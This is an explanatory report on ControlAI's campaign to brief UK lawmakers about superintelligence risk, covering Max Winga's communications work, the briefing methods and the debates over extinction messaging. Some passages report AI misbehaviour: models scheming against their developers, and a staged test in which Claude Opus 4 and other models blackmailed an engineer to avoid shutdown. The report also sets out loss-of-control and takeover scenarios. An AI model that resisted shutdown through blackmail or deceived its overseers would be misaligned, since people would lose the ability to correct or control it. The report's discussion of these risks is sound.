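# Max Winga and ControlAI's campaign to brief UK lawmakers on superintelligence

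## The campaign, its statement and Max Winga's job in it

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all tasks. No such system exists yet. Since autumn 2024, ControlAI's staff have been meeting UK parliamentarians to explain why they believe superintelligence could kill all humans, and to ask them to sign a short public statement. Max Winga is a communicator at ControlAI. He hosts its podcast, gives interviews and advises on videos for the general public. His colleague Leticia García Martínez leads the work with parliamentarians.

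Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. In the UK, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a usual legal form for non-profits. In the United States, it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for social welfare groups, which may lobby, according to ControlAI's *About Us*. Miotti (2026) wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that fewer than 15 people did all of the organisation's work between December 2024 and January 2026, which included briefings in Canada, Germany and the United States as well as the UK.

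ControlAI argues on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to contain or control it, and that it could cause human extinction wherever someone built it. If that is right, even good rules in one country would not protect anyone from a developer in another, so ControlAI wants superintelligence prevented everywhere. Under Miotti's plan, lawmakers and the public must first learn of the danger. Governments that take it as seriously as nuclear war can then pass national bans and negotiate agreements modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. In online comments, Miotti called a global ban the precondition for any plan to build superintelligence safely, and wrote that ControlAI has not decided whether anyone should eventually try.

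Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026. They think these forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate how complicated the real world is. ControlAI's case depends more on the systems companies are trying to build next than on existing ones, so much of the disagreement is about how far and how fast AI will advance, and whether anyone will know how to control it by then.

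In the UK, ControlAI approaches MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and totals of "UK lawmakers" include all three groups. MPs sit in the elected House of Commons, where governments win or lose votes on their bills. Peers sit in the unelected House of Lords, which revises bills and can delay them. The devolved legislatures are the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly. Their members can't vote on bills at Westminster, so their signatures add public weight to the campaign but no potential votes for a UK-wide law. ControlAI addresses its written invitation only to MPs and peers, but its list of supporters also includes Patrick Harvie from the Scottish Parliament, Lee Waters from the Senedd and Naomi Long from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

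### What a supporter signs

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. In the first, ControlAI reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They did so in a one-sentence declaration in 2023. Its signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the AI company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind). In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that she relies on these signatories because a policy adviser who simply announces that AI could wipe out humanity has to prove it on the spot, and lacks the standing to do so.

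ControlAI left out the second half of the original declaration, which compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither version contains a probability or a date. A parliamentarian could in principle agree that the declaration's signatories said this while thinking them wrong, but that would be an odd reason to sign. García Martínez takes a signature to mean that the supporter acknowledges the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it.

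The statement then praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, for boosting growth, innovation and public services. This lets parliamentarians back the campaign without opposing all AI, and it fits Miotti's remark that ControlAI does not support a coalition against technology in general. But the general-purpose chatbots and agents that most people now use are neither specialised nor superintelligent, and the statement does not define superintelligence, so readers cannot tell whether these systems' successors would count as superintelligent. ControlAI's home page defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", but that definition is not part of what supporters sign.

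The boldest claim comes next, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement doesn't attribute this prediction to experts, so supporters endorse it in their own name, and it uses "would" where a cautious drafter might have put "could". The word "extinction" appears only in the opening sentence, where the statement attributes it to experts. Miotti therefore stays within the text when he describes a coalition of lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. He goes a little beyond it in one online comment, which says that dozens of UK lawmakers recognise *extinction risk* as such a threat, because this combines two sentences into a claim that neither makes.

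The statement ends with a request that the UK deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", meaning rules with legal force in place of voluntary commitments by companies. Labour made this promise in its manifesto for the 2024 election, which it won, so a Labour MP can sign without departing from the party's platform. The statement doesn't specify what the regulation should contain. Compulsory safety tests, a licensing system or a new regulator would each satisfy it.

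Parliamentarians can become supporters by email. They agree only to have their name and face appear beside the statement on ControlAI's website, not to vote a certain way, speak in a debate or sponsor a bill. ControlAI has also prepared a full draft bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the Prime Minister's office. It would like a member who is willing to go further to introduce the bill.

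Supporting the campaign's statement does not mean calling for a prohibition, which would make developing superintelligence illegal. Regulation can allow a company to develop it under conditions. ControlAI itself wants a prohibition. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". According to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI deliberately started with the milder statement to raise awareness and build a coalition. Once parliamentarians understood the problem better, its staff moved on to the case for a prohibition.

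A proposed ban has since reached Parliament in a bill separate from the campaign statement. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel is also on the campaign's list of supporters. Some of the others have called for a prohibition too, but a lawmaker's name under the campaign statement does not show whether they support one. A visitor to ControlAI's home page could assume that they all do, because a headline about prohibiting superintelligence is at the top and the number of UK lawmakers who support the campaign comes soon after it.

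### Winga's part

Winga is a physicist who worked on AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, before he moved to advocacy. He now works full-time at ControlAI, warning people about the risks of AI, according to its profile of him, *Max Winga*. The profile omits dates, where he studied and who employed him as a researcher. ControlAI describes his speciality as explaining technical subjects in conversations that "regular people" can follow. His interview topics include how AI differs from earlier technologies and what governments and individuals can do to prevent a catastrophe. The Washington Post and BBC Arabic have carried his comments.

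His job title is less certain than his duties. ControlAI's team page lists him as "Policy Analyst", but the page is undated and, judging by García Martínez's titles, probably old. She called herself a policy adviser in May 2025, the team page lists her as "Senior Policy Advisor, UK", and by 20 March 2026, the date of the copy in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI About Page*, she was "UK Parliamentary Engagement Lead". If she held those titles in that order, Winga was a policy analyst at some point between May 2025 and March 2026, and perhaps before or after. One secondary record calls him "Creator Outreach & Systems Lead", which would suit his work on videos better. That title does not appear on ControlAI's team page, there is no firm date for when he took it up, and it is unclear whether it replaced the older one.

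The podcast is the work most clearly his own. ControlAI (2025) launched it with Winga as host, and its listing has three episodes totalling a little over three hours. In the first, ControlAI's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*, he interviewed Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, and Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, about ways to prevent extinction. The second episode features Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the third features Dr Waku, an AI research scientist with a YouTube channel. Winga also appears on other people's programmes. The description of The Peter McCormack Show's *The 5-Year Countdown to AI Extinction* calls him "an AI safety advocate from Control AI" and does not mention Parliament.

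Far more people have seen the videos that ControlAI makes with established online creators. It had good reason to use their audiences, because it had almost none of its own. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One paid collaboration with a creator in 2025 reached 1.6 million, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored reached 1.8 million. Miotti counts 14 such videos up to January 2026, with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them, though the number of people who watched the videos may be very different.

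A view is also weak evidence that a video persuaded the viewer. The newspaper noted that videos paid for by AI safety groups do not always mention the direst forecasts, and that some keep to topics such as how fast the technology is improving. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously.

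Winga's contribution was advice on scripts. ControlAI says he advised on more than a dozen of its partner videos, including "We've Lost Control of AI", and that these have gathered millions of views. The number is close to Miotti's figure of 14, so Winga probably advised on most of them. This isn't enough to credit him with the audience, because the creators brought their followers and ControlAI paid for at least some of the videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Miotti on the strategy and does not mention Winga, and no source credits Winga with the 1.6 million or the 1.8 million.

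This public work can reach Parliament indirectly. ControlAI runs an online tool for writing to representatives, and Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people in the US and the UK have used it to contact lawmakers. García Martínez believes the letters helped her. She says that as more constituents wrote in, the issue became more pressing for MPs and they found it easier to engage. Someone who watches a video that Winga advised on might write such a letter, and the MP who receives it might then accept a meeting. Nobody has published figures on how often that happens.

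García Martínez is responsible for the meetings. She describes herself as leading ControlAI's engagement with UK parliamentarians, and by February 2026 she had held more than 150 meetings with them and their teams. She trained as an economist and has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics.

No known source records Winga attending a meeting with a lawmaker, and his ControlAI profile lists his media work but no briefings. He could still have attended one. Two members of staff went to most of García Martínez's meetings, and she does not name the second. She also praises colleagues with scientific training and research experience for their work "informing lawmakers and the public", a description that could include Winga but fits Samuel Buteau at least as well. Buteau was a senior AI safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec research institute, and now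 leads the briefings of Canadian MPs and senators, according to ControlAI.

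## How the briefings were run, as the staff who gave them describe it

Almost all descriptions of the briefings come from the people who gave them. García Martínez published her first report in May 2025, after briefing more than 70 parliamentarians, and a second in early 2026, by which time she had held about twice as many meetings. She wrote the reports partly as advice for other campaigners, so they are frank about awkward moments, but they are recollections rather than minutes. In a 2026 assessment of the campaign, lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, note that MPs do not disclose such meetings, so there is no public register to check the reports against.

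Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126, and the other 14 were for staffers only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. If those percentages apply to all 140, she reached about 59 of the 650 MPs or their offices. Everyone in the sample had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more curious about AI than the average parliamentarian. She doesn't say how many ignored or declined her invitation.

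Accounts of when the campaign began differ by a few months. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the start of systematic briefing to November, the month ControlAI also gives. The Torchbearer assessment counts from December, when the period covered by ControlAI's impact report begins. These dates are compatible if a few early meetings came before a wider campaign. In her first report, García Martínez says she initially looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI and found this slow, which would explain a change of pace in the autumn. Calculating the campaign's speed from December leaves out about three months of work.

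### Why ControlAI wants names in public

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Gabriel Alfour, who devised it, recalls in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that ControlAI first ran short campaigns on the Bletchley AI summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. It then tried traditional advocacy on superintelligence, but he found it hard to tell how much ControlAI was contributing to events. Under the new plan, staff would tell everyone with a role in the democratic process about the danger and ask each to take a public position.

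ControlAI wants the position to be public because it believes a problem must become common knowledge before anyone can solve it. Miotti uses "common knowledge" to mean that people know that other people know about the risk. An MP who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to find the idea outlandish. Once she sees that dozens of them have put their names to the position, speaking up is less risky for her. Adding her own name then makes it easier for the next MP to do the same, which agreeing privately at the end of a meeting would not.

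Miotti, Amadori and Alfour extend the argument to governments in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. Ministers who negotiated a ban would have to give up economic and military advantages, and they could easily ignore a demand from one small faction. The pressure would have to come from many sources at once. It would also have to be about extinction specifically, because the three think a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures.

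The briefings are based on the assumption that ignorance is the main obstacle. Alfour divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and getting them to act. He says ControlAI skips the persuasion because people already care about staying alive. One reader objected that this might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that lawmakers would not pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money unless they accepted the worldview behind it. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last.

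García Martínez's experience partly supports the objection. Much of her first report is about answering doubts, which is persuasion in the ordinary sense, and at that stage two-thirds of the lawmakers she had met had not signed. Some may have agreed with her but had other reasons not to sign.

### From a cold email to a speech in Parliament

ControlAI's staff had no insider contacts in Parliament when they started. They sent cold emails, and García Martínez was surprised by how many parliamentarians agreed to meet. When someone didn't reply, she wrote again, often more than once. She reasoned that parliamentarians receive so much correspondence that getting an answer depends on an email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested. She also got a few meetings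 just by greeting people by name in the lobby.

MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Few offices could research AI themselves, so many parliamentarians found a 45-minute briefing useful.

Before a meeting, García Martínez looked up the parliamentarian's past remarks in Hansard, the official record of debates. When two people brief together, she recommends that one bring warmth and the other clarity, a lesson she seems to have learned partly from a colleague. An MP once offered to fetch them coffee before a short meeting that was already running late. García Martínez looked at the queue and declined, but her colleague asked for a black americano. The colleague explained afterwards that visitors who make time only for their talking points look as if they are selling something.

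García Martínez begins the explanation by handing over the list of people who signed the 2023 declaration on extinction risk. She explains who the leading scientists are and points out the heads of the AI companies. Some parliamentarians look uncomfortable, and she tells them that she felt the same. She then asks what could be worrying the people who build the technology, and answers that AI is "grown, not built", a phrase she borrows from other campaigners. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas in modern AI a neural network learns patterns from huge amounts of data. Its developers cannot tell from looking at the result how it works or what it will do.

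She then explains the risk that people lose control of such systems. Her evidence includes experiments on models that scheme against their developers' intentions, run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. She also cites Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. To show that voters care, she uses a poll that ControlAI commissioned with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She also brings press articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

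She argues for regulation by analogy. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must run trials before they sell a medicine. If AI is comparably dangerous, she says, its developers should have to meet a similar standard. She acknowledges that a critic could reject the comparison, and most sceptics would probably do so, because superintelligence, unlike bridge collapse, has never been observed. The analogy also supports licensing better than prohibition, because governments set standards for bridges rather than banning them. ControlAI can answer that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so any real safety test would amount to a ban for now.

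ControlAI's policy proposals in 2025 already included both regulation and prohibition, although its campaign statement asked only for binding regulation. In replies to readers, García Martínez described an independent regulator that would license large cloud providers, some applications, and the training of any model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The regulator could also forbid the development of superintelligence.

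She keeps the pitch simple because parliamentarians who sign will have to defend their decision in their own words. About 80% of it stays the same between meetings, and she uses the rest to try out new arguments, preferably on staffers, who ask more questions and give franker feedback. According to Miotti, ControlAI revises its briefing every week based on these meetings.

Staff end the briefing by asking the lawmaker to support the statement. Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel, in which a company measures how many people go from each step to the next. They chose signatures partly because these are easy to count, so even a new graduate could be told to increase the number. They later began counting public declarations as well, meaning spoken or written remarks in which a lawmaker explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. A declaration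 counts only if ControlAI had already briefed that lawmaker, though this does not show that the lawmaker spoke because of the briefing.

The last step is action in Parliament, such as a question to a minister, a debate or an amendment to a bill. García Martínez started raising it earlier in the conversation after a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian complained that one could go home very aware and still not know what to do. An MP knows how to take up a bus route that doesn't reach part of a constituency, but no single lawmaker can stop superintelligence. Alfour likewise says that finding something suitable for each lawmaker to do takes a lot of work.

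### What parliamentarians knew and how they reacted

In the first months, García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot occasionally, for example to help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". That was before May 2025, and people who use today's much stronger systems may have a different first impression. But in April 2026, Miotti and colleagues reported that most of the lawmakers they met, in the UK and abroad, had never heard of the 2023 declaration or had extinction risk explained to them.

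García Martínez writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer has programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down when they do so. Some had assumed that a system only does what somebody has told it to do. Others trusted companies to police themselves. One said that the board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, and García Martínez asked in response whether boards always work perfectly.

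Some lawmakers suspected that AI executives talk about extinction to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is good evidence that they are sincere, though not that they are right. Other lawmakers were more pessimistic, pointing out that governments haven't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She used this to argue for acting before a technology is released.

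Her colleagues have become less confident in the declaration that opens the briefing. She describes parliamentarians reading down the list of signatories and noticing how prominent they are. Miotti and colleagues write that politicians care little that someone once signed a statement, because they would expect a person who feared the death of everyone to keep talking about it. Both reactions could be common, since a list of famous names may be enough to win a hearing before the signatories' later silence starts to look odd.

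Party mattered less than García Martínez had expected. A parliamentarian's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or worked on technology law. She says she described the problem the same way to Labour and Conservative politicians and made the same request. The main difference was that she asked Labour members to deliver on their own government's promise, and Conservatives to hold the government to it. She met only people who had agreed to a meeting, so she could not have noticed if one party's members turned her down more often.

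She is wary of compliments because parliamentarians and their staff, she writes, are usually polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. She looks instead at whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to host an event. This is sensible, but signing is also an easy way to please a visitor. One sceptical reader of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* searched online for what five randomly chosen MPs on the list had said about AI. The reader found a speech on superintelligence by one of them, Ben Lake, whose Facebook page also had a post about meeting ControlAI. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks on other subjects, such as deepfakes and data centres. The sample is tiny and a web search misses a lot, but this is one of the few checks by someone outside the campaign.

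A better test would compare parliamentarians who had a briefing with similar ones who did not. ControlAI could have run this test by inviting a random half of the parliamentarians first, but there is no sign that it did. lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others, on subjects from climate policy to an EU referendum. This comparison may help a donor judge how fast the campaign moved, but it cannot show what the same parliamentarians would have done without a briefing. They also disclose that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft.

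### How support spread

García Martínez remembers three phases. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, especially the very first, because staff were still working out how to explain the problem and nobody wanted to be alone on the list. From there to 40 or 50, support grew in step with the number of briefings. After that it grew faster than ControlAI's effort, as supporters introduced their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

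The published numbers fit this account fairly well up to early 2026. The campaign had about 25 supporters in May 2025, based on the figure in her first report of one in three of 70-odd parliamentarians. By late February 2026 it had 112, a gain of almost 90, although she had briefed only about 55 more parliamentarians. Many of the new supporters must have been people she had briefed earlier or had not briefed at all. Support then grew by just 13 in the ten weeks to early May, although Alfour had expected it to "only snowball from here". That is between five and six a month, down from almost ten a month over the previous nine months. Ten weeks is a short time, and staff were by then also working on debates and legislation.

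García Martínez herself points to two changes besides the introductions: the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and how visible AI had become in everyday life. Either could have made a lawmaker more willing to sign in late 2025 than a year earlier, regardless of what colleagues were doing.

Constituents' emails also played a part. People who use the current version of ControlAI's online tool call for a law against developing superintelligence, a stronger demand than the one in the campaign statement. According to Miotti, people in the UK and the US had sent more than 160,000 messages through ControlAI's tools by January 2026, or about five per user.

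The UK share appears to be much smaller, at just over 10,000 emails from ControlAI's UK subscribers, according to lgonza and the co-author. They estimate that these emails alone brought in five to ten supporters. Most were sent in the second half of 2025, too late to explain the early growth. The emails may have done more by making MPs willing to accept a meeting, as García Martínez believes. That would not apply to peers, who have no constituents and make up about a third of her sample.

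### The advice to leave out "extinction"

Staffers and MPs warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a text with "extinction" in it. García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed they were right. She kept the word because leading experts had used it, and she did not think it was her place to soften their message. Alfour heard similar warnings from policy experts, some of whom told him to work on "current issues" instead.

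She has since drawn a rule about feedback from the episode. She asks whether an opinion comes from two, five or twenty people, and she changes minor things readily, but she wants far more evidence before giving up a message she cares about deeply. This caution protected the statement from a forecast that turned out to be wrong. It could also keep a campaigner attached to a bad idea, since people are often worst at judging the beliefs they hold most dearly.

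More than 100 parliamentarians signed, so the claim that nobody would was wrong. But ControlAI never offered a milder text to a comparable group, so it is unclear whether "extinction" was the best word to use. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that ControlAI won over more than 100 parliamentarians this way but argues that many people find a warning of extinction hard to act on. It cites Seismic Foundation surveys in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as such warnings became more common. The fall could have other causes, and parliamentarians can ask questions during a 45-minute briefing, whereas members of the public reading a headline have no one to ask.

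## What Winga has said about lawmakers and the extinction message

Winga talks about extinction mainly to the public, and he began before he hosted ControlAI's podcast. His speech "A Stark Warning About Extinction" was online by October 2024. In January 2025, the former journalist John Sherman interviewed him on The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, which introduced him as an "AI Safety Research Engineer". If that title was current, he probably joined ControlAI in the following months, after García Martínez had started her briefings.

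The first episode of ControlAI's podcast came out on 10 May 2025. According to the transcript in Longterm Wiki's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti*, Winga opened it by describing a race to build systems "vastly smarter than humans" and asked Connor Leahy why people should worry. The episode with Steven Adler, ControlAI's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Warns AI Companies Will Lose Control of AI* (2025), followed on 24 June. Winga also gave an interview on The Peter McCormack Show, apparently in July.

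Winga's fullest known statement of his views in print is *People deserve to know this threat is coming*, an interview with the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate. The article is undated, but it says China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation "last month", days after the Trump administration announced its AI policy. Both events took place in July 2025, so the interview is almost certainly from August.

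No known quotation from Winga describes how any lawmaker reacted to the extinction message. He may have discussed this on McCormack's show or in his later debate with Sherman, but neither has a known transcript. In print he discusses governments and countries, not individual lawmakers, so García Martínez remains the main source on how parliamentarians respond. Miotti's incomplete list of witnesses at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk includes himself and Buteau but not Winga.

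### His case for stopping superintelligence

Winga believes that most people don't know about the danger and would care if they did. He told CryptoSlate that AI companies have "blindsided the world" with their speed and that most people "aren't aware of what the endgame is". He says the companies themselves see a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. The article attributes that range only to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and calls it a chance of extinction. Winga attributes one executive's estimate to the whole industry, though he describes the outcome more cautiously, since a catastrophe on that scale could leave survivors.

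Polls only partly support his diagnosis. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, reports that about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Many of them have evidently heard of the danger without making it a priority. They may still not know that leading AI researchers take it seriously, and events in September 2026 suggest that learning this can alarm people. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, millions of people discovered that such researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction, and an online panic broke out, according to Axios (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

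Winga thinks governments know enough about superintelligence to race for it but not "enough to realize why that is a really bad idea". He gives the AI policies of the Trump administration and the UK as examples. He may be too generous to them, because ministers can understand the warnings and still press on. They may think the risk is small or expect a rival to go ahead anyway, in which case more information would do little to change their minds.

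Winga responds to the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first by arguing that nobody can win the race. Whether the US or China builds it, he says, "It's the superintelligence that wins", because it would be more capable than the people trying to restrain it. They could lose control suddenly, or gradually as they put AI systems in more and more powerful positions. In 2025 he thought the point of no return could be two to five years away.

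CryptoSlate supports this with experiments on existing models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had access to emails about an engineer's affair and information that he was going to shut it down. It blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies did so in 79 to 96%. The situations were staged, but the results are good evidence that developers could not reliably prevent such behaviour at the time. Winga's claim is much broader, covering systems that don't exist yet and every possible developer. A government that thinks it has even a modest chance of keeping control still has a reason to race, so his argument works only on governments that accept this claim.

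Winga thinks countries can stop the race by agreement. He says training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so nobody will build superintelligence in a basement "for a very, very long time". He also says China only really started racing after the West told it to, and points to past international action on nuclear arms, bioweapons and human cloning. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, because several countries kept their weapons. If Winga is right about loss of control, an agreement on superintelligence would have to stop every country from having one.

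The United States is the hardest country to bring into an international ban on superintelligence. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, told members of the European Parliament that the Paris climate agreement had also faced years of American resistance. He added that making advanced chips depends on Dutch machines with German optics. The chip argument is better, because countries that cut their emissions without the US still slow global warming, whereas a ban on superintelligence would fail if American companies could keep developing it.

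Winga says a ban would buy time even if it can't hold for 1,000 years. To achieve one, he wants "deep buy-in at scale", with people in every country pressing their governments to act.

### Had any country recognised the risk?

Winga told CryptoSlate that "no country has made an official statement yet" recognising extinction risk as a threat that needs action. The UK had come close in 2023, when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that recognised the challenge of keeping control of increasingly autonomous systems. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the summit also took seriously, "at least implicitly", the idea that companies might build AI with general, human-level abilities. In the declaration they signed at the summit, governments warned of catastrophic harm but not of extinction.

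Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was more explicit. In a speech a few days before the summit, he quoted the 2023 expert declaration on extinction risk, then told people not to lose sleep over it. This was an official acknowledgement of a sort, but it fell well short of declaring a threat and promising to deal with it.

A year after Winga's interview, ControlAI was still asking the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a peer and former Labour MP, was leading the campaign, which had the backing of more than 125 UK lawmakers. Winga's claim therefore seems right about formal government positions, at least in the UK, but it leaves out that a prime minister had mentioned extinction in public.

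### The 99-to-1 vote in the US Senate

CryptoSlate cites the defeat of a ten-year US moratorium on state AI laws as evidence that contacting politicians works. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure in July 2025. According to the article, this followed "a massive effort by concerned citizens to use ControlAI's tools" and fill up voicemail boxes in Congress. Those are the interviewer's words, but they introduce Winga's statement that "Real change can happen from this".

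The article gives no figure for how many people used the tools to oppose the moratorium. Many others also opposed it, including state attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors. The margin was so wide that a campaign could have swung 40 senators without changing the result. Senators often join the side that is clearly winning, so the contest may have been closer than the final count suggests, and calls and messages may have mattered more. But no one can say how much of that pressure came through ControlAI.

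The vote is even weaker evidence for the extinction message. It was about who may regulate AI, and a senator who wanted to protect state laws on deepfakes or children's safety had reason enough to oppose the moratorium. If anything, it shows how many people will unite against the AI industry's wishes when they don't need to share the same reasons.

### The debate in Brussels

Winga debated Sherman on whether to talk about extinction directly or begin with harms that people already experience. The debate took place at PauseCon, a volunteer gathering that PauseAI held in Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026. Sherman released the recording on 15 March as The AI Risk Network's *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026). Both men take extinction risk seriously, and Sherman describes his podcast as solely about it.

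Sherman complained that nothing was working fast enough. Polls showed 80% public support, but almost nobody was turning up. He also argued that laws and treaties alone would not save anyone. The episode description lists other arguments without saying who made them, including local opposition to data centres and making unsafe AI bad for business. Both fit what Sherman has said since. In a conversation with the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, he argued that revolts against data centres give people a sense of agency. As The AI Risk Network summarises the point, when a town stops a project from one of the world's largest companies, it becomes harder to believe that the public is powerless. So while Winga blames inaction on ignorance, Sherman blames it more on people feeling powerless.

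Winga's other statements suggest how he would have answered. "Extinction is not a buzzword", he told CryptoSlate, and he said it means the death of every man, woman and child. A campaign about another issue may win concessions only on that issue. If residents complain about their electricity bills, for example, a company can pay for its own power and carry on with the same research. ControlAI's leaders share this worry.

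Winga also defends the extinction message on the grounds that, even if there is no chance of success, "people deserve to know that this threat is coming". This is a claim about what people are owed, so a poll showing that another message recruits more activists would not refute it.

Elena Schlossberg, a later guest on Sherman's show, had spent 12 years fighting data centres in Virginia when she appeared in May 2026. She had never heard the case for extinction risk put the way Sherman put it to her. She doubted that AI would become self-aware, but she thought it could make mistakes fast enough to cause a catastrophe, and she agreed that development should slow down. Winga could cite her as a veteran opponent of the industry who still hadn't known the argument, though Sherman could reply that she was willing to listen because they already had a cause in common.

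### Whether the public would respond as lawmakers did

The strongest evidence against opening with extinction comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the foundation found existential risk, which includes extinction, ranks lowest among the public's concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

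Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and warnings about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. Seismic has a stake in the result because it promotes the kind of campaign the paper recommends, but ControlAI has published no comparable test of its own message.

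The paper's explanation is less convincing than its data. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. Yet *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move public opinion. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That explains why the danger felt real, but not why viewers weren't put off by so much death. The YouTuber Drew Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video about an AI blackmail experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then drew 10 million views. But a click is much easier to get than a letter to an MP, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a bold message can catch people's attention before they dismiss it.

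People can rank a risk low and still worry about it. In an international poll covered by GZERO Media (2026), AI "taking control" was among the most common fears and a major source of anxiety for many respondents. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that people worried much more about present problems than about a future catastrophe. Reading about existential threats increased their fear of such threats, but present problems still worried them more. This suggests campaigners can talk about extinction without making people forget about jobs or biased systems.

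ControlAI's success with parliamentarians is compatible with all of this. Its staff needed signatures from people who had agreed to meet them and whose work includes judging risks to the country. Seismic, however, wants to know what would get ordinary people to campaign.

The gap between politicians and the public was visible at PauseCon. Inside the European Parliament, one member, Brando Benifei, called loss of control a real threat, and another, Saskia Bricmont, saw momentum towards a moratorium on AI development. According to PauseAI, about 100 people demonstrated outside afterwards.

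Low public interest might be a reason to brief politicians first. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. They expect this to favour the technology industry in the US, so they want to mobilise voters through everyday concerns. Campaigners could talk to lawmakers about extinction and to voters about jobs. But Winga wants constituents to demand action on superintelligence itself, and people who are worried about their jobs will mostly write to their MPs about jobs. The paper does not show that laws passed in response to such concerns would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

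## Results on record in signatures, debates and bills

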